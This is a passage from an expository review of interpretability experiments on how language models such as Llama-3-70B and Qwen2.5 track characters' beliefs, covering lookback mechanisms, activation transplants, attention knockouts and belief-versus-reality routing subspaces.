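Here r is the residual-stream vector at a token, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The pointer is part of r_final and the address is part of r_s. They don't have to be identical, as long as the matrices turn them into a query and a key with a high dot product. The head then fetches

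W_O Σ_s (weight on s × W_V r_s)

where the learned matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from the tokens it has selected. This part carries the payload.

An invented example with small vectors shows how the binding lookback works. Let (1, 0) stand for "first" and (0, 1) for "second", with the character's ID written before the container's. The address at "beer" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the one at "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1). A question about Carla and the cup produces the pointer (0, 1, 0, 1). Its dot product is 0 with the address at "beer" and 2 with the address at "coffee". If the head's matrices multiply these dot products by 4, the scores are 0 and 8. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, "coffee" gets over 99.9% of the weight that the two drinks share.

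A question about Carla and the bottle produces the pointer (0, 1, 1, 0), which half matches each address. Both scores are 4, so the two drinks get equal weight. The right answer is "unknown", but the algorithm that Prakash and colleagues give in pseudocode only describes how the model finds a drink. It has no step that turns a failed match into the word "unknown".

### Coffee, tea and beer

The most informative transplant tests the answer lookback. Both stories end with the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, but Carla goes second in the original story and first in the counterfactual one.

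| | Original story | Counterfactual story |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with tea |
| Second sentence | Carla fills the cup with coffee | Bob fills the bottle with water |
| Correct answer | coffee | tea |
| Ordering ID of the correct drink | second | first |

The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the final token is the colon. The researchers copy the vector at the colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time, and check which drink the model outputs.

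After layer 56, the model answers "tea" in all 80 cases. Since the original story doesn't mention tea, the answer lookback must be over by this depth, and the final token holds its payload.

At layers 34 to 52, the same edit makes the model answer "beer". In the algorithm, the colon in the counterfactual run holds only a pointer at this stage, "first drink", which replaces "second drink" in the original run. The later layers then carry out the answer lookback on the original story's tokens, where the first drink is beer. The result of the edit changes from "beer" to "tea" between layers 52 and 56, so the lookback must take place there.

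"Beer" is strong evidence because the most obvious alternative explanations predict other results. As in the marble example, a third answer means that the copied vector didn't yet hold the answer word. If it held the names "Carla" and "cup", which later layers looked up in the story, the model would output "coffee", because the question is the same in both stories and Carla's cup holds coffee in the original. An edit with no effect would also produce "coffee". Damage to the model's computation might sometimes produce "beer", but Prakash and colleagues saw it consistently across this range of layers. The counterfactual story never mentions beer, so the word has to come from the original story, and the information that selects it has to come from the copied vector.

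Swapping only a small part of the vector is also enough to redirect the lookup or replace the answer. In an early version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues report subspaces of 9 and 30 dimensions, chosen from 500 candidate directions, for these two swaps at the final token.

To see which attention heads could carry out the lookup, the team projected each head's query weights onto the directions that hold the pointer and measured the size of the result. Heads in the later layers read most strongly from those directions, and their value weights line up with the directions that hold the answer. This fits the account, but it is weaker evidence than the transplant because it shows which heads can read the pointer, not that the model depends on them.

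### Moving the addresses

The algorithm ends at the final token. To test the earlier steps, the team worked backwards through the story, starting with the drink tokens, which hold the addresses according to this account.

For this test, the counterfactual story has the same people, containers and drinks as the original, but its two sentences are in the opposite order. The researchers copy the vector at each drink in the counterfactual run to the same drink in the original run. The text stays the same, but "beer" now carries the IDs of the second character and the second container, and "coffee" carries those of the first. The question still leads to the IDs that Carla and the cup have in the original story, which are both "second". The binding lookback should therefore select "beer", and the model does answer "beer", most reliably when the researchers swap the vectors at layers 33 to 38.

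The lower end of this range makes sense because in earlier layers the model hasn't finished writing the addresses at the drink tokens, so after an early swap it writes the original ones. The upper end is harder to explain. The answer lookback at layers 52 to 56 still has to find a drink by its ordering ID, and the swap reverses those IDs too. If the model followed the algorithm exactly, swapping the drink tokens should keep producing "beer" until about layer 52. By layer 38 the model may also have begun to identify the drink in a way that the algorithm leaves out.

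### Changing the labels at their source

On this account, the IDs stored at the drink tokens come from the character and container words. To test this with the coffee and tea stories, the team copied the vectors at "Carla", "Bob", "cup" and "bottle" from the counterfactual run to the same words in the original run, so that each word kept its identity but took on the opposite ordering ID. They also froze the vectors at the drink tokens at their values from the unedited run.

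This edit marks Carla and the cup as "first". The question picks up the new IDs and produces the pointer "first character, first container". The frozen drink tokens keep their old addresses, in which "first, first" belongs to beer, so the model should answer "beer". It does when the swap is made at layers 20 to 34.

Without freezing, the effect disappears and the model still answers "coffee". The account predicts this too, because the model builds both the pointer and the addresses from the same character and container words. If the drink tokens can change, the address at "coffee" also becomes "first, first", and the new pointer matches it. Similarly, a cloakroom guest still gets the right coat if the attendant changes the number on both the ticket and its hook, but gets someone else's if only the ticket changes.

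An unchanged answer is weak evidence on its own, but the same edit does change the answer when the researchers freeze the drink tokens, so it must alter something the model uses. The two results also count against the idea that the model matches only names. Replacing "Carla" with "Carla" doesn't change the name, so a model that matched only names would answer "coffee" with or without freezing.

The layer ranges fit the order of the steps. The character and container words hold the labels at layers 20 to 34, and the drink tokens hold the addresses from about layer 33. The final token holds the pointer from layer 34 and the answer after layer 56.

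### One label at a time

In all of these swaps, the character's and the container's IDs change together. The results would be the same if the model used a single ID for the whole sentence, so the team also changed the two IDs separately. The original story for this test is the one where Carla fills the cup with tea and Bob fills the bottle with water. The question asks about one person and the other person's container, and the unedited model answers "unknown". The vectors come from the story with beer and coffee, where every ID is the other way round.

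| Question in the original story | Label that the edit changes | Pointer after the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | Carla, from first to second | second character, second container | water |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | the bottle, from second to first | first character, first container | tea |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | the cup, from first to second | second character, second container | water |

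The first two rows show that the model keeps separate labels for characters and containers. The question is the same in both, but changing Carla's label makes the model answer with Bob's drink, while changing the bottle's label makes it answer with Carla's drink. Like "beer" in the main experiment, "water" and "tea" are answers that neither unedited run gives, since the original gives "unknown" and the counterfactual gives "coffee".

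The team changed Carla's label in two places, at her name in the story (with the addresses frozen) and at her name in the question. The second edit needs no freezing, because the question comes after the drinks and cannot affect the addresses. This edit shows that the pointer forms at the character and container words in the question before it moves to the final token. In the early version of the paper, the labels in the question needed subspaces of at most 5 dimensions for the character and 7 for the container. The labels at the story's own words needed up to 29 and 58 dimensions, and the combined swap of characters and containers used 167. The labels may become compact only once the model has copied them from the story's words, or the search may have included unnecessary directions.

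These experiments also come closest so far to providing the test that steering experiments lack. They change whose belief the model looks up, and the account predicts exactly which drink the model will name for that character.

### Other models and a third character

Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is a fifth the size of Llama-3-70B, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is almost six times as large as Llama-3-70B, again with 80 samples for each. The results from both models fit the same two lookbacks. The Qwen result adds more evidence because a different company trained that model, while the two Llama models share much of their design. To save computing power, the team swapped only whole vectors in these replications, so they don't show that the labels fill only a few directions in the other models. The prediction of a third answer doesn't depend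 on small subspaces, though, so its main support also applies to these models.

When a story has only two drinks, a signal to switch to "the other drink" could produce some of the same answers as a pointer to a specific drink. The team therefore repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and again found both lookbacks. All three models could answer questions about these longer stories when no character sees another.

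A list of three is short, and ordering IDs become less reliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Ann loves pie". Geiger also co-wrote the lookback paper. The study used pairs of lists designed so that three ways of finding the answer lead to three different words.

- **Original list:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves, and the answer is tea.
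- **Counterfactual list:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves, and the answer is pie.

The researchers copy the final token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector holds the position "second in the list", the model should answer "jam". If it holds the name "Ann" (the lexical mechanism, as Gur-Arieh's team calls it), the model should answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie" itself (the reflexive mechanism), the model should answer "pie".

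In longer lists, with 20 groups of three linked items each, Gemma-2-2B relied on position near the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others were items close to the one position predicted, which suggests that the position information was imprecise. The model relied heavily on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. The same mixture appeared in all nine models, including Llama-3.1-70B. A causal model that combines all three mechanisms predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

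The result with beer still holds, because with two drinks a lookup by name would have given "coffee", and the model didn't output that. But Prakash's stories could not have revealed a reflexive pointer. A pointer to "tea" has no target in a story without tea, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues note about such transplants in general, so only the pointer by position could take effect. The coffee and tea experiment therefore shows that Llama-3-70B uses order to find the drink, but it can't rule out other mechanisms. In a story with a dozen characters, the other two mechanisms would probably matter more.

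### What a belief is on this account

Prakash and colleagues describe the model's representation of a belief as a binding of character, object and state, which the model looks up to answer a question that requires it. The location of the binding is partly explained by the design of language models, in which a token's vector can depend only on the text up to that token. The vector at "Carla" in the story therefore can't contain "coffee", which comes later. The drink token is the first place where all three pieces of information are available, and the experiments find them together there.

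Work on stories without beliefs supports the idea that models look things up on demand. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* is about texts in which objects go into and out of boxes. Its experiments (2026) indicate that models gather information in parallel once the question makes clear which information is relevant, rather than updating a record of each box as they read. CausalToM's stories could not have tested this because nobody in them refills a container.

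*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) points out that the believer in such a binding is just one component of the address and doesn't mark off a separate space for that person's beliefs. Carla's label works the same way as the cup's, so the account doesn't require a "Carla's belief" direction of the kind that probing studies look for. A probe might still find one, because the drink tokens hold information about who goes with which drink.

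Prakash, Shapira and colleagues say in a set of conference slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, that models appear to solve these tasks with a coherent algorithm instead of relying on memory. The transplants rule out the simplest kind of memorization, since a model reciting a stored story would not switch to beer when it receives the pointer from a story about tea. They are weaker evidence against a stored template with blanks for the first and second character, container and drink, because filling in those blanks would require almost exactly this kind of lookup.

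A larger limitation is that nobody in these stories has a false belief. Carla is right about the cup and has no belief about the bottle. A record of who put which drink into which container is enough to answer all four questions, and would also answer a question about actions, such as what Carla poured into the cup. The experiments show in detail how the model finds that record, but they provide no evidence that it treats "believes" differently from "poured". Carla would have to see Bob fill his bottle to have a belief about what is in it. For stories in which she can see him do so, Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookup, the visibility lookback.

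## Transplanting whether a character saw the event

Whether Carla sees Bob fill his bottle is a separate fact from what the bottle contains and from what she believes. It acts as a gate that decides which events enter her belief:

belief after an event = the new state, if the character saw the event

belief after an event = the belief before it, if the character did not

For Sally, the gate decides between "basket" and "box". In the drinks stories, it decides between "unknown" and the name of a drink.

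*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) introduced BigToM, whose story template has a separate slot for what the character perceives. The reader has to infer the character's belief from that perception.

"Seeing" here means finding out in any way. In one story that Sahin and colleagues use, Jennifer learns her friend's new hair colour by phone. Finding something out doesn't always change a belief about the object itself. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records who had access to each event and, separately, whose own belief it changed. If someone already knows where a cake is and then learns that Ben saw it too, her belief about Ben changes but her belief about the cake stays the same.

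### Knowing who saw it and using that knowledge

A model can work out who saw an event and still get the belief wrong. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) labeled each sentence of the ToMi stories, and each line of a set of conversations, with the characters who perceived it. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, to name those characters. The models averaged 78% on the stories and 93% on the conversations, and most did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief stories.

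The researchers then gave the models the correct list of perceivers and asked about beliefs. The list hardly helped, and the models still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) used the same ToMi stories but put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before every event Liam had missed. This substantially raised accuracy on false beliefs without lowering it on true ones.

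Both additions state who missed what, but only the second states how that affects what the character knows. The models in these two studies are old by current standards, but the results suggest that identifying who was present is a separate step from using that information to determine what each character knows. Neither study examined the models' internal computations, so neither could show where that second step happens.

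### From "cannot observe" to "can observe"

Prakash and colleagues looked for it with transplants in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They added two sentences to the end of the drinks story, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." With these sentences, Bob has a belief about what is in Carla's cup, so the correct answer is "coffee". If the first sentence says "cannot" instead, the correct answer is "unknown".

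In the original story, the character in the question cannot observe the other character. The counterfactual is a different story in which the character can. If a transplant carries over only the fact of seeing, the answer should change from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. The team copied three groups of vectors, one layer at a time.

| Vectors copied from the counterfactual run | Layers at which the answer changes as predicted |
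|---|---|
| the visibility sentences | 10 to 23 |
| the question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| both groups together | from 10 on |

The first row shows that between layers 10 and 23, the visibility sentences hold a signal that the rest of the model has not yet used. Replacing this signal, which Prakash and colleagues call the visibility ID, is enough to give the character a belief. They don't explain why the effect starts only at layer 10. In the first layers, the vectors probably still represent the words of the other story, which may not fit the original.

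The second row shows that the information has reached the question by about layer 31. The later part of that range is less informative because the final token holds a finished drink word from about layer 56, and copying it at those layers doesn't test anything about visibility.

### The gap between layers 24 and 31

At layers 24 to 31, copying both groups works, but copying either one alone fails. Prakash's team explains this with a third lookback, which has the same parts as the binding and answer lookbacks. One copy of the visibility ID stays at the visibility sentences as an address, and another moves to the question and answer tokens as a pointer. When the two match, attention brings a payload from the visibility sentences to the question.

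Suppose the edit takes place at layer 27.

1. If it changes only the visibility sentences, the address now comes from "can observe", but the pointer at the question still comes from "cannot observe". They don't match, and the model answers "unknown".
2. If it changes only the question and answer tokens, the pointer is new and the address is old. Again they don't match.
3. If it changes both, they match, the lookback goes through, and the model names the drink.

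An edit at layer 15 only needs to cover the visibility sentences, because the model hasn't made the pointer yet and will make it from the edited signal. At layer 35 the lookback is over and the question tokens already hold the payload, so the address no longer matters.

As with the two signals in the marble example, changing one has no effect while the other is missing, so editing either place alone makes it look unimportant. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that this is a general weakness of patching one site at a time. In 171 of 185 runs of three models on other tasks, the interaction they expected between two sites was over ten times more visible (in mean square) when they patched both sites together.

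The joint edit's success is weak evidence for a lookback by itself. The visibility sentences end the story, so only those sentences and the tokens after them can depend on who sees whom. Copying both groups replaces everything that the change in visibility could have affected, so the edit should work under almost any account. The evidence for a match comes from the failure of both smaller edits at the same layers.

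A gradual transfer could also produce that failure. Attention heads in several layers might each move part of the signal, and the model might need most of it before it stops answering "unknown". Halfway through the transfer, neither place would hold enough of the signal alone. Editing the queries and keys of the heads that connect the two places could distinguish this explanation from one in which a pointer must match an address. Prakash's team didn't report such an edit for visibility.

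### The same edits on false beliefs

The team found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also repeated the three edits on BigToM. That test matters more for the question of belief, because if Noor misses the swap, she is mistaken about the milk rather than just ignorant.

Here the two stories differ in whether the protagonist's belief is true or false, and the transplant should switch the answer to the other state in the original story. If Noor missed the swap, changing this so that she saw it should change the answer from "oat milk" to "almond milk". If she saw it, changing this so that she missed it should change the answer back to "oat milk". In Llama-3-70B, copying the sentence about what she saw worked up to layer 17, copying the question worked after layer 26, and copying both worked at every layer. As before, neither worked alone in the middle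 layers, but this gap starts and ends earlier.

This is the closest the lookback experiments come to a false belief in the usual sense. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because the stories are too irregular for the full set of experiments. They also found that the subspaces for the different kinds of information differ between the two sets of stories. The model seems to follow similar steps in both, but a direction found on the drinks stories would not necessarily control the answers in BigToM.

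### What the visibility lookback brings back

These edits don't identify the payload. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the ordering ID of the observed character. If Bob can see Carla, the model would retrieve "second character" when asked about Bob, and could use that label to find Carla's drink. But the model would give the same answer if the payload were a general signal that Bob knows what is going on, or a signal that merely stops it from answering "unknown". With only two characters, Bob has nobody else to observe. Sahin and colleagues note that a pointer is similarly hard to distinguish from a simple bias toward one answer in their own experiments, which have two candidate answers.

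A third character would help distinguish an ordering ID from a general signal. If Bob can see Carla but not Dan, an ordering ID for Carla would give Bob a belief about her cup but not about Dan's glass, while a general signal would give him beliefs about both. Prakash's team wrote stories with three characters and visibility sentences, but none of their three models could answer the questions consistently, so the team ran no transplants on those stories.

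Their evidence about the payload comes from another method, attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It prevents one token from collecting information from another. The researchers add a mask to the attention score before the model converts scores into weights:

weight on token s ∝ exp(score of s + mask of s)

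The mask is normally 0. Setting it to −∞ makes the weight exactly 0, and the other tokens share the attention. Geva and colleagues used this knockout on prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". Blocking the final token from attending to the company's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Unlike a transplant, which tests what a vector at one position holds, a knockout tests whether information has to travel along a particular route.

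Prakash's team cut the second visibility sentence off from the first visibility sentence, the story sentence about the observed character, or both. They then restored the connection one layer at a time and measured how often the transplant still worked. Every version of this knockout reduced its success. Up to about layer 15, this is because the visibility sentence mentions both characters, and their ordering IDs have to reach it before the model can use it. But accuracy stayed low after that, especially with both sentences blocked, so the visibility sentence must also receive other necessary information. The researchers speculate that this information is about the observed character, but the knockout doesn't identify it.

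You et al. applied knockouts to longer stories, in which several events move an object and different characters know about different events. In two newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, they blocked the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph at a time. When the model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the event that determines the character's belief lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. A drop of 12.1 nats divides the probability by about 180,000. Blocking random paragraphs made almost no difference.

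So these models, too, go back to a particular event to answer a question about a belief. Their mistakes often came from going back to the wrong one. For example, when asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks, a model might use the event that determines what Amy herself thinks. When a wrong answer matched a shorter chain of beliefs like this, hiding the paragraph for the shorter chain had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3. These knockouts can't show how a model determines which events a character knows about, because hiding a paragraph removes both the location and the information about who was there.

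Selecting the right event is still hard for stronger models. On You's questions about a single character's belief, GPT-6 Sol scored 92% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5% without extended reasoning.

### Changing who was seen in the text

Steele and colleagues tested the gate without examining the model's internals. In one of their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. They then swapped the two painters' names in the last sentence, so that Carol sees Ben but not Anna and should think the cup is red.

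The swap changed the answer in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B, with 200 cases per model. The beliefs in these cases are derived, meaning the reader has to infer them from what Carol saw. The team compared them with asserted beliefs, where the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue. Adding a clause about who saw whom to the asserted-belief texts left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases for both Qwen models and 95% for Mistral.

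One half of the comparison is less demanding than the other. The painting story always has two colours to choose from, but the example Steele's team gives of an asserted belief has only one. If the added clause doesn't name another colour, a model that repeats the only colour in the text will also give an unchanged answer.

Another test on GPT-4o-mini avoids this problem by making the two kinds of information conflict. The text first states that a character believes the object is one colour, and then someone paints it another. Each version has 80 cases.

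| What follows the assertion | Answer that the model gave | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The character sees the painting | the painted colour | 0.912 |
| The character does not see the painting | the asserted colour | 0.838 |
| The character sees it, and the text then repeats the assertion | the asserted colour | 1.000 |

A model that always repeated the last colour would fail in the second row, where the painted colour comes last. A model that always preferred what a character saw to what the text asserts would fail in the third. The update rule at the start of this section fits all three rows if an assertion counts as an event that resets the belief. However, the test covered only one closed model, and Steele's team hadn't repeated it on an open model that they could edit.

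The assertion also informs only the reader, since nobody in the story speaks to the character. A different conflict arises when a character watches someone move an object and then hears, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. She then has to decide whether to trust what she saw or what she heard. Sahin and colleagues note that they did not test this case.

### Editing the text and editing the model's state

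The swap of painters and the visibility transplant change the same kind of fact, but they support different conclusions. The swap edits only the text, so the model reads an ordinary story and its internal state is not altered directly. When the answer changes in 99% of cases, it must depend on the sentence about who saw whom, and the result can't be due to an unnatural internal state. But the test changes only the input and measures only the output, so the result fits any process that would produce those answers from that text. A rule such as "find the name after 'sees' and give that person's colour" would produce the same answers, whether or not the model represents Carol's belief in any richer sense.

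A transplant changes the model's state partway through its computation, so it can show that the information is still at the visibility sentences at layer 20 and has reached the question by layer 35. Changing the story's wording could not reveal this. But a transplant can also create combinations of states that no story produces. At layer 27, one of the single edits pairs a sentence state from "can observe" with question tokens that the model computed from "cannot observe". The model answers "unknown", but because this mismatch never occurs in normal reading, the answer is only indirect evidence of how the model reads an intact story.

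The painting stories could also help identify the payload. Carol sees either Anna or Ben, and models with 7 billion parameters answer almost perfectly in both cases, so a general signal that Carol is well informed can't explain their answers. Copying the internal state from a story where she sees Ben but not Anna into one where she sees Anna but not Ben would test whether the model retrieves a label for a particular person. Steele and colleagues leave locating this step in the model to future work and adopt the visibility lookback from Prakash's team as their account of it. Their own activation edits concern what happens to the colour afterwards, when derived and asserted beliefs appear to end up in the same place.

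## The view that belief and reality share a slot and differ in how it is read

In the texts that Steele and colleagues use for these edits, a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red. It has to keep both colours available, because the question could be about either. The model might mark "blue" as Anna's belief and "red" as reality. Or it might store both colours in the same way, without such marks, and select one when it reaches the question. The team's experiments, published in July 2026, favour the second possibility. The researchers call the part that holds a colour the value slot, and the part that chooses between belief and reality the router.

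### One cup and three questions

The basic text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence in one of three forms, as in these examples.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | blue |
| "In reality, the cup is" | red |
| "The cup is" | usually red |

The bare question in the last row mentions neither belief nor reality. Depending on the model, 75% to 100% of answers give the true colour. This default is useful because an edit that changes the answer to "blue" must supply something the question's wording leaves out.

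The text always contains two different colours, so a model can't succeed by copying the only colour mentioned. The two sentences come in either order, so repeating the latest colour would be right only half the time. Steele (2026) has released similar texts in the *Mental Spaces Corpus*, with the controls listed for each item, but these are not the exact items behind the published results.

Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, still tend to repeat the latest colour. The researchers therefore put four worked examples before the question, worded so that a copying rule would not help. The models they later edited answered 82% to 100% of belief questions correctly and gave the true colour instead at most 3% of the time. In Qwen2.5-3B, the examples produced only a strategy that depended on sentence order, so the main experiments use models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

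### Stated and inferred beliefs

The first experiment compares asserted beliefs, which the text states, with derived beliefs, which the model must infer from who saw the cup being painted. In both cases the researchers edit the model's state at the colour word that determines the answer. They use DAS to search for a subspace of that state that controls the answer. If they swap in that part of the state from a text with "green" in place of "blue", the model should report that Anna thinks the cup is green. They then apply the subspace found on asserted beliefs to derived ones, and vice versa.

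On base models, transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97, where 1 means the transferred subspace works as well as one found on the same kind of belief. An edit learned only from sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue" therefore has most of the effect on unstated beliefs that an edit learned from unstated beliefs would have.

The subspaces for asserted and derived beliefs share about three directions, which the researchers call the core, and each also has directions of its own. To measure the overlap, the researchers find the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them, then the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. Two adjoining walls of a room share one direction in this sense, the vertical line where they meet.

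The number three may reflect the choice of colours more than anything about beliefs. The texts use four colours, and the differences between four points span at most three dimensions, so three directions are enough to turn any colour into any other. With eight colours, the core might well be larger.

Instruction training made the transfer lopsided in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its subspace for derived beliefs still controlled asserted ones well (0.89), but its subspace for asserted beliefs recovered only 0.47 of the effect on derived ones. Steele's team suggests that the training added to the part specific to derived beliefs and left the core in place. The imbalance can't be a general effect of such training, because OLMo-2-7B-Instruct showed nearly equal transfer in both directions.

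The team's companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-14B on two other kinds of text. For colours in a painting, transfer was 0.64 from asserted to derived and 0.51 in reverse. For counterfactuals, such as what colour a cup would be if things were different, it was 0.33 and 0.86, respectively. The counterfactual imbalance disappeared in Mistral-Small-24B, so the overlap is a more reliable finding than the difference between directions.

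### The same directions for belief and reality

The second experiment tests whether the slot represents Anna's beliefs differently from the truth. The researchers edit the colour in the belief sentence to find a subspace that controls answers to belief questions. They then use the same subspace on reality questions, whose answers depend on the colour in the other sentence. If the model stored believed colours and true colours along different directions, the subspace should have almost no effect on these answers.

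It works nearly as well as one found on reality questions, and the same holds in reverse.

| Base model | Belief questions right | Reality questions right | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

A random subspace had an effect of about 0.03. On Qwen2.5-7B, transfer stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. Transfer also hardly changed when the worked examples no longer resembled the test sentences. When materials replaced the colours, transfer was 0.94 on Qwen2.5-14B. The Qwen2.5-7B results need some caution, because only one of five samples of texts met the accuracy requirement for both kinds of question. All five met it on Qwen2.5-14B, where transfer ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

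Belief and reality share a format, meaning that the same few directions hold the colour for both. The term "shared slot" can wrongly suggest that they also share a location. The model holds "blue" at one colour word and "red" at another, so neither overwrites the other, and each edit changes only the word that the question calls for.

Put that way, the result is less surprising, because "blue" is the same word whether it follows "Anna believes the cup is" or "In reality the cup is". A subspace that only recorded which colour word the text contains would transfer just as well. A related test in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* suggests that such subspaces hold less than everything the model knows about a colour. The text gave an object's colour and a rule for sorting objects by colour, with blue and green ones going to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, editing a subspace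 trained to control the reported colour changed that colour in every case but never changed who received the object. If the subspace had held everything the model knew about the colour, the recipient should have changed too. The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B, where the same kind of edit changed the recipient 49% of the time.

The finding also concerns only the directions that control the answer. A probe can still tell from the colour word's full vector whether it came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. While Qwen3-32B reads about one character, its state also contains the previous character's traits, but the model relies on the state at each character's own description to answer a question like "Is anyone in the story tall?" The paper also uses the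 word "slots", but for separate sets of directions for the current and the previous character.

### Copying a frame without its colour

If the slot holds colours in a neutral format, the model must distinguish belief from reality somewhere else. Steele's team looked at the end of the question, where the model has to choose a colour. Each question asks about either belief or reality, which they call its frame. To test whether they could change the frame alone, they copied part of the model's state from a separate text, the anchor, about a different object in a different colour. An anchor for the cup text might be "Anna believes the hat is green."

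The splice works as follows.

1. Run the model on the anchor and save its state.
2. Run it on the cup text with the bare question. It answers "red", the true colour.
3. Run it on the cup text again. At the question's final token, replace the part of the state that lies in a small trained subspace with the corresponding part from the anchor.
4. Read off the new answer.

Because the anchor has its own colour, each possible answer has a different explanation.

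| Answer after the splice | Explanation |
|---|---|
| red | The edit had no effect |
| green | The copied state brought the anchor's colour with it |
| blue | The copied state selected the belief frame, and the model took the colour from the cup text |

The model answered "blue" in every case, never the anchor's colour. An anchor about reality had the opposite effect, changing the answer from the believed colour to the true one every time. This held for Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with 90 test items each. The selected colour received a probability of about 0.99.

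The logic is the same as in the experiment with coffee, tea and beer, and it depends on the mismatched colour. If the anchor had said "Anna believes the hat is blue", the same answer could have come straight from the anchor. An experiment with paintings in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* had this problem, because the copied state came from a text whose colour was itself the expected answer. Even a splice along a random direction in Qwen2.5-3B gave that answer in 58% of cases. When the team repeated the experiment with a mismatched colour, the model switched to the colour in its own text, and the copied colour appeared in at most 13% of cases.

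The result is slightly weaker than it looks because the subspace was trained. The search can pick directions that carry the frame but not the anchor's colour, so the splice shows only that such directions exist. The state at the end of the question may still contain colour in other directions.

Other work has found the same division between choosing an item and holding it. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) took the query vectors of certain attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model while it was finding the fruit in a list, and moved them into a run where it was finding a vehicle in a different list. In 86% of cases the model then chose the fruit in the new list, although neither unedited run would have given that answer. In false-belief stories, Sahin and colleagues also found a signal at the final token that influences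 where later heads attend without specifying the location.

### Separate routers for belief and reality

The splice alone can't rule out a cruder signal. The cup text has only two colours, so a copied instruction to give "the other one" would turn "red" into "blue" and "blue" into "red" without representing either frame. A single direction with belief at one end and reality at the other could produce the same swaps.

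Both explanations predict that one subspace could switch answers to either the believed colour or the true one. To test this, Steele and colleagues took the subspace that had switched answers to the believed colour and tried to use it to switch them to the true colour, and vice versa. The swapped subspaces recovered at most 0.20 of the effect in the main results and at most 0.28 in any model, below the team's limit of 0.30 for calling the two routers separate. The team set this limit before testing models outside the Qwen family, so it was a prediction made in advance only for Mistral and OLMo-2, where the swapped subspaces had almost no effect (0.01 at most).

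The two subspaces are also nearly perpendicular, with angles of about 74 to 79 degrees between their closest directions. This adds little, because randomly chosen small subspaces are usually close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The stronger evidence is that neither router works in place of the other.

In Qwen2.5-14B the small remaining effect was uneven. The belief router recovered 0.16 of the switch to reality, while the reality router recovered only 0.01 of the switch to belief. Steele's team links this to the models' habit of answering the bare question with the true colour, as if reality were the default and belief had to be marked. But Mistral and OLMo-2 have the same habit without this unevenness, so the habit doesn't depend on it.

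To check whether a router merely detects the word "believes", the researchers trained one on sentences with that verb and applied it to sentences with "reckons" and "is convinced". It still selected the right frame, and the anchor's colour appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. They ran this paraphrase control only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all three wordings attribute a belief outright. In two further checks, removing a router from an unedited run disrupted the answers it should control, but a secondary control on the splice failed in the Qwen models.

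These results explain how two careful studies of the same model could disagree. Researchers who edited only the colour words would find that belief and reality use the same directions and might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them, even though it answers both questions correctly. Editing only the end of the question would reveal two separate subspaces and suggest that the model stores beliefs apart from facts. In Steele's account, the colour words determine which colours are available, and the end of the question determines which one the model reports.

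### Where lookbacks fit in

Steele's team considers this account compatible with the lookbacks of Prakash and colleagues. They treat the visibility lookback as one of two ways to fill the value slot. If the text asserts a belief, its colour goes into the slot directly, but if the model has to infer the belief, it first looks back at what the character saw, and the result ends up in the same subspace. The companion paper describes the lookback and the router as two stages of one mechanism.

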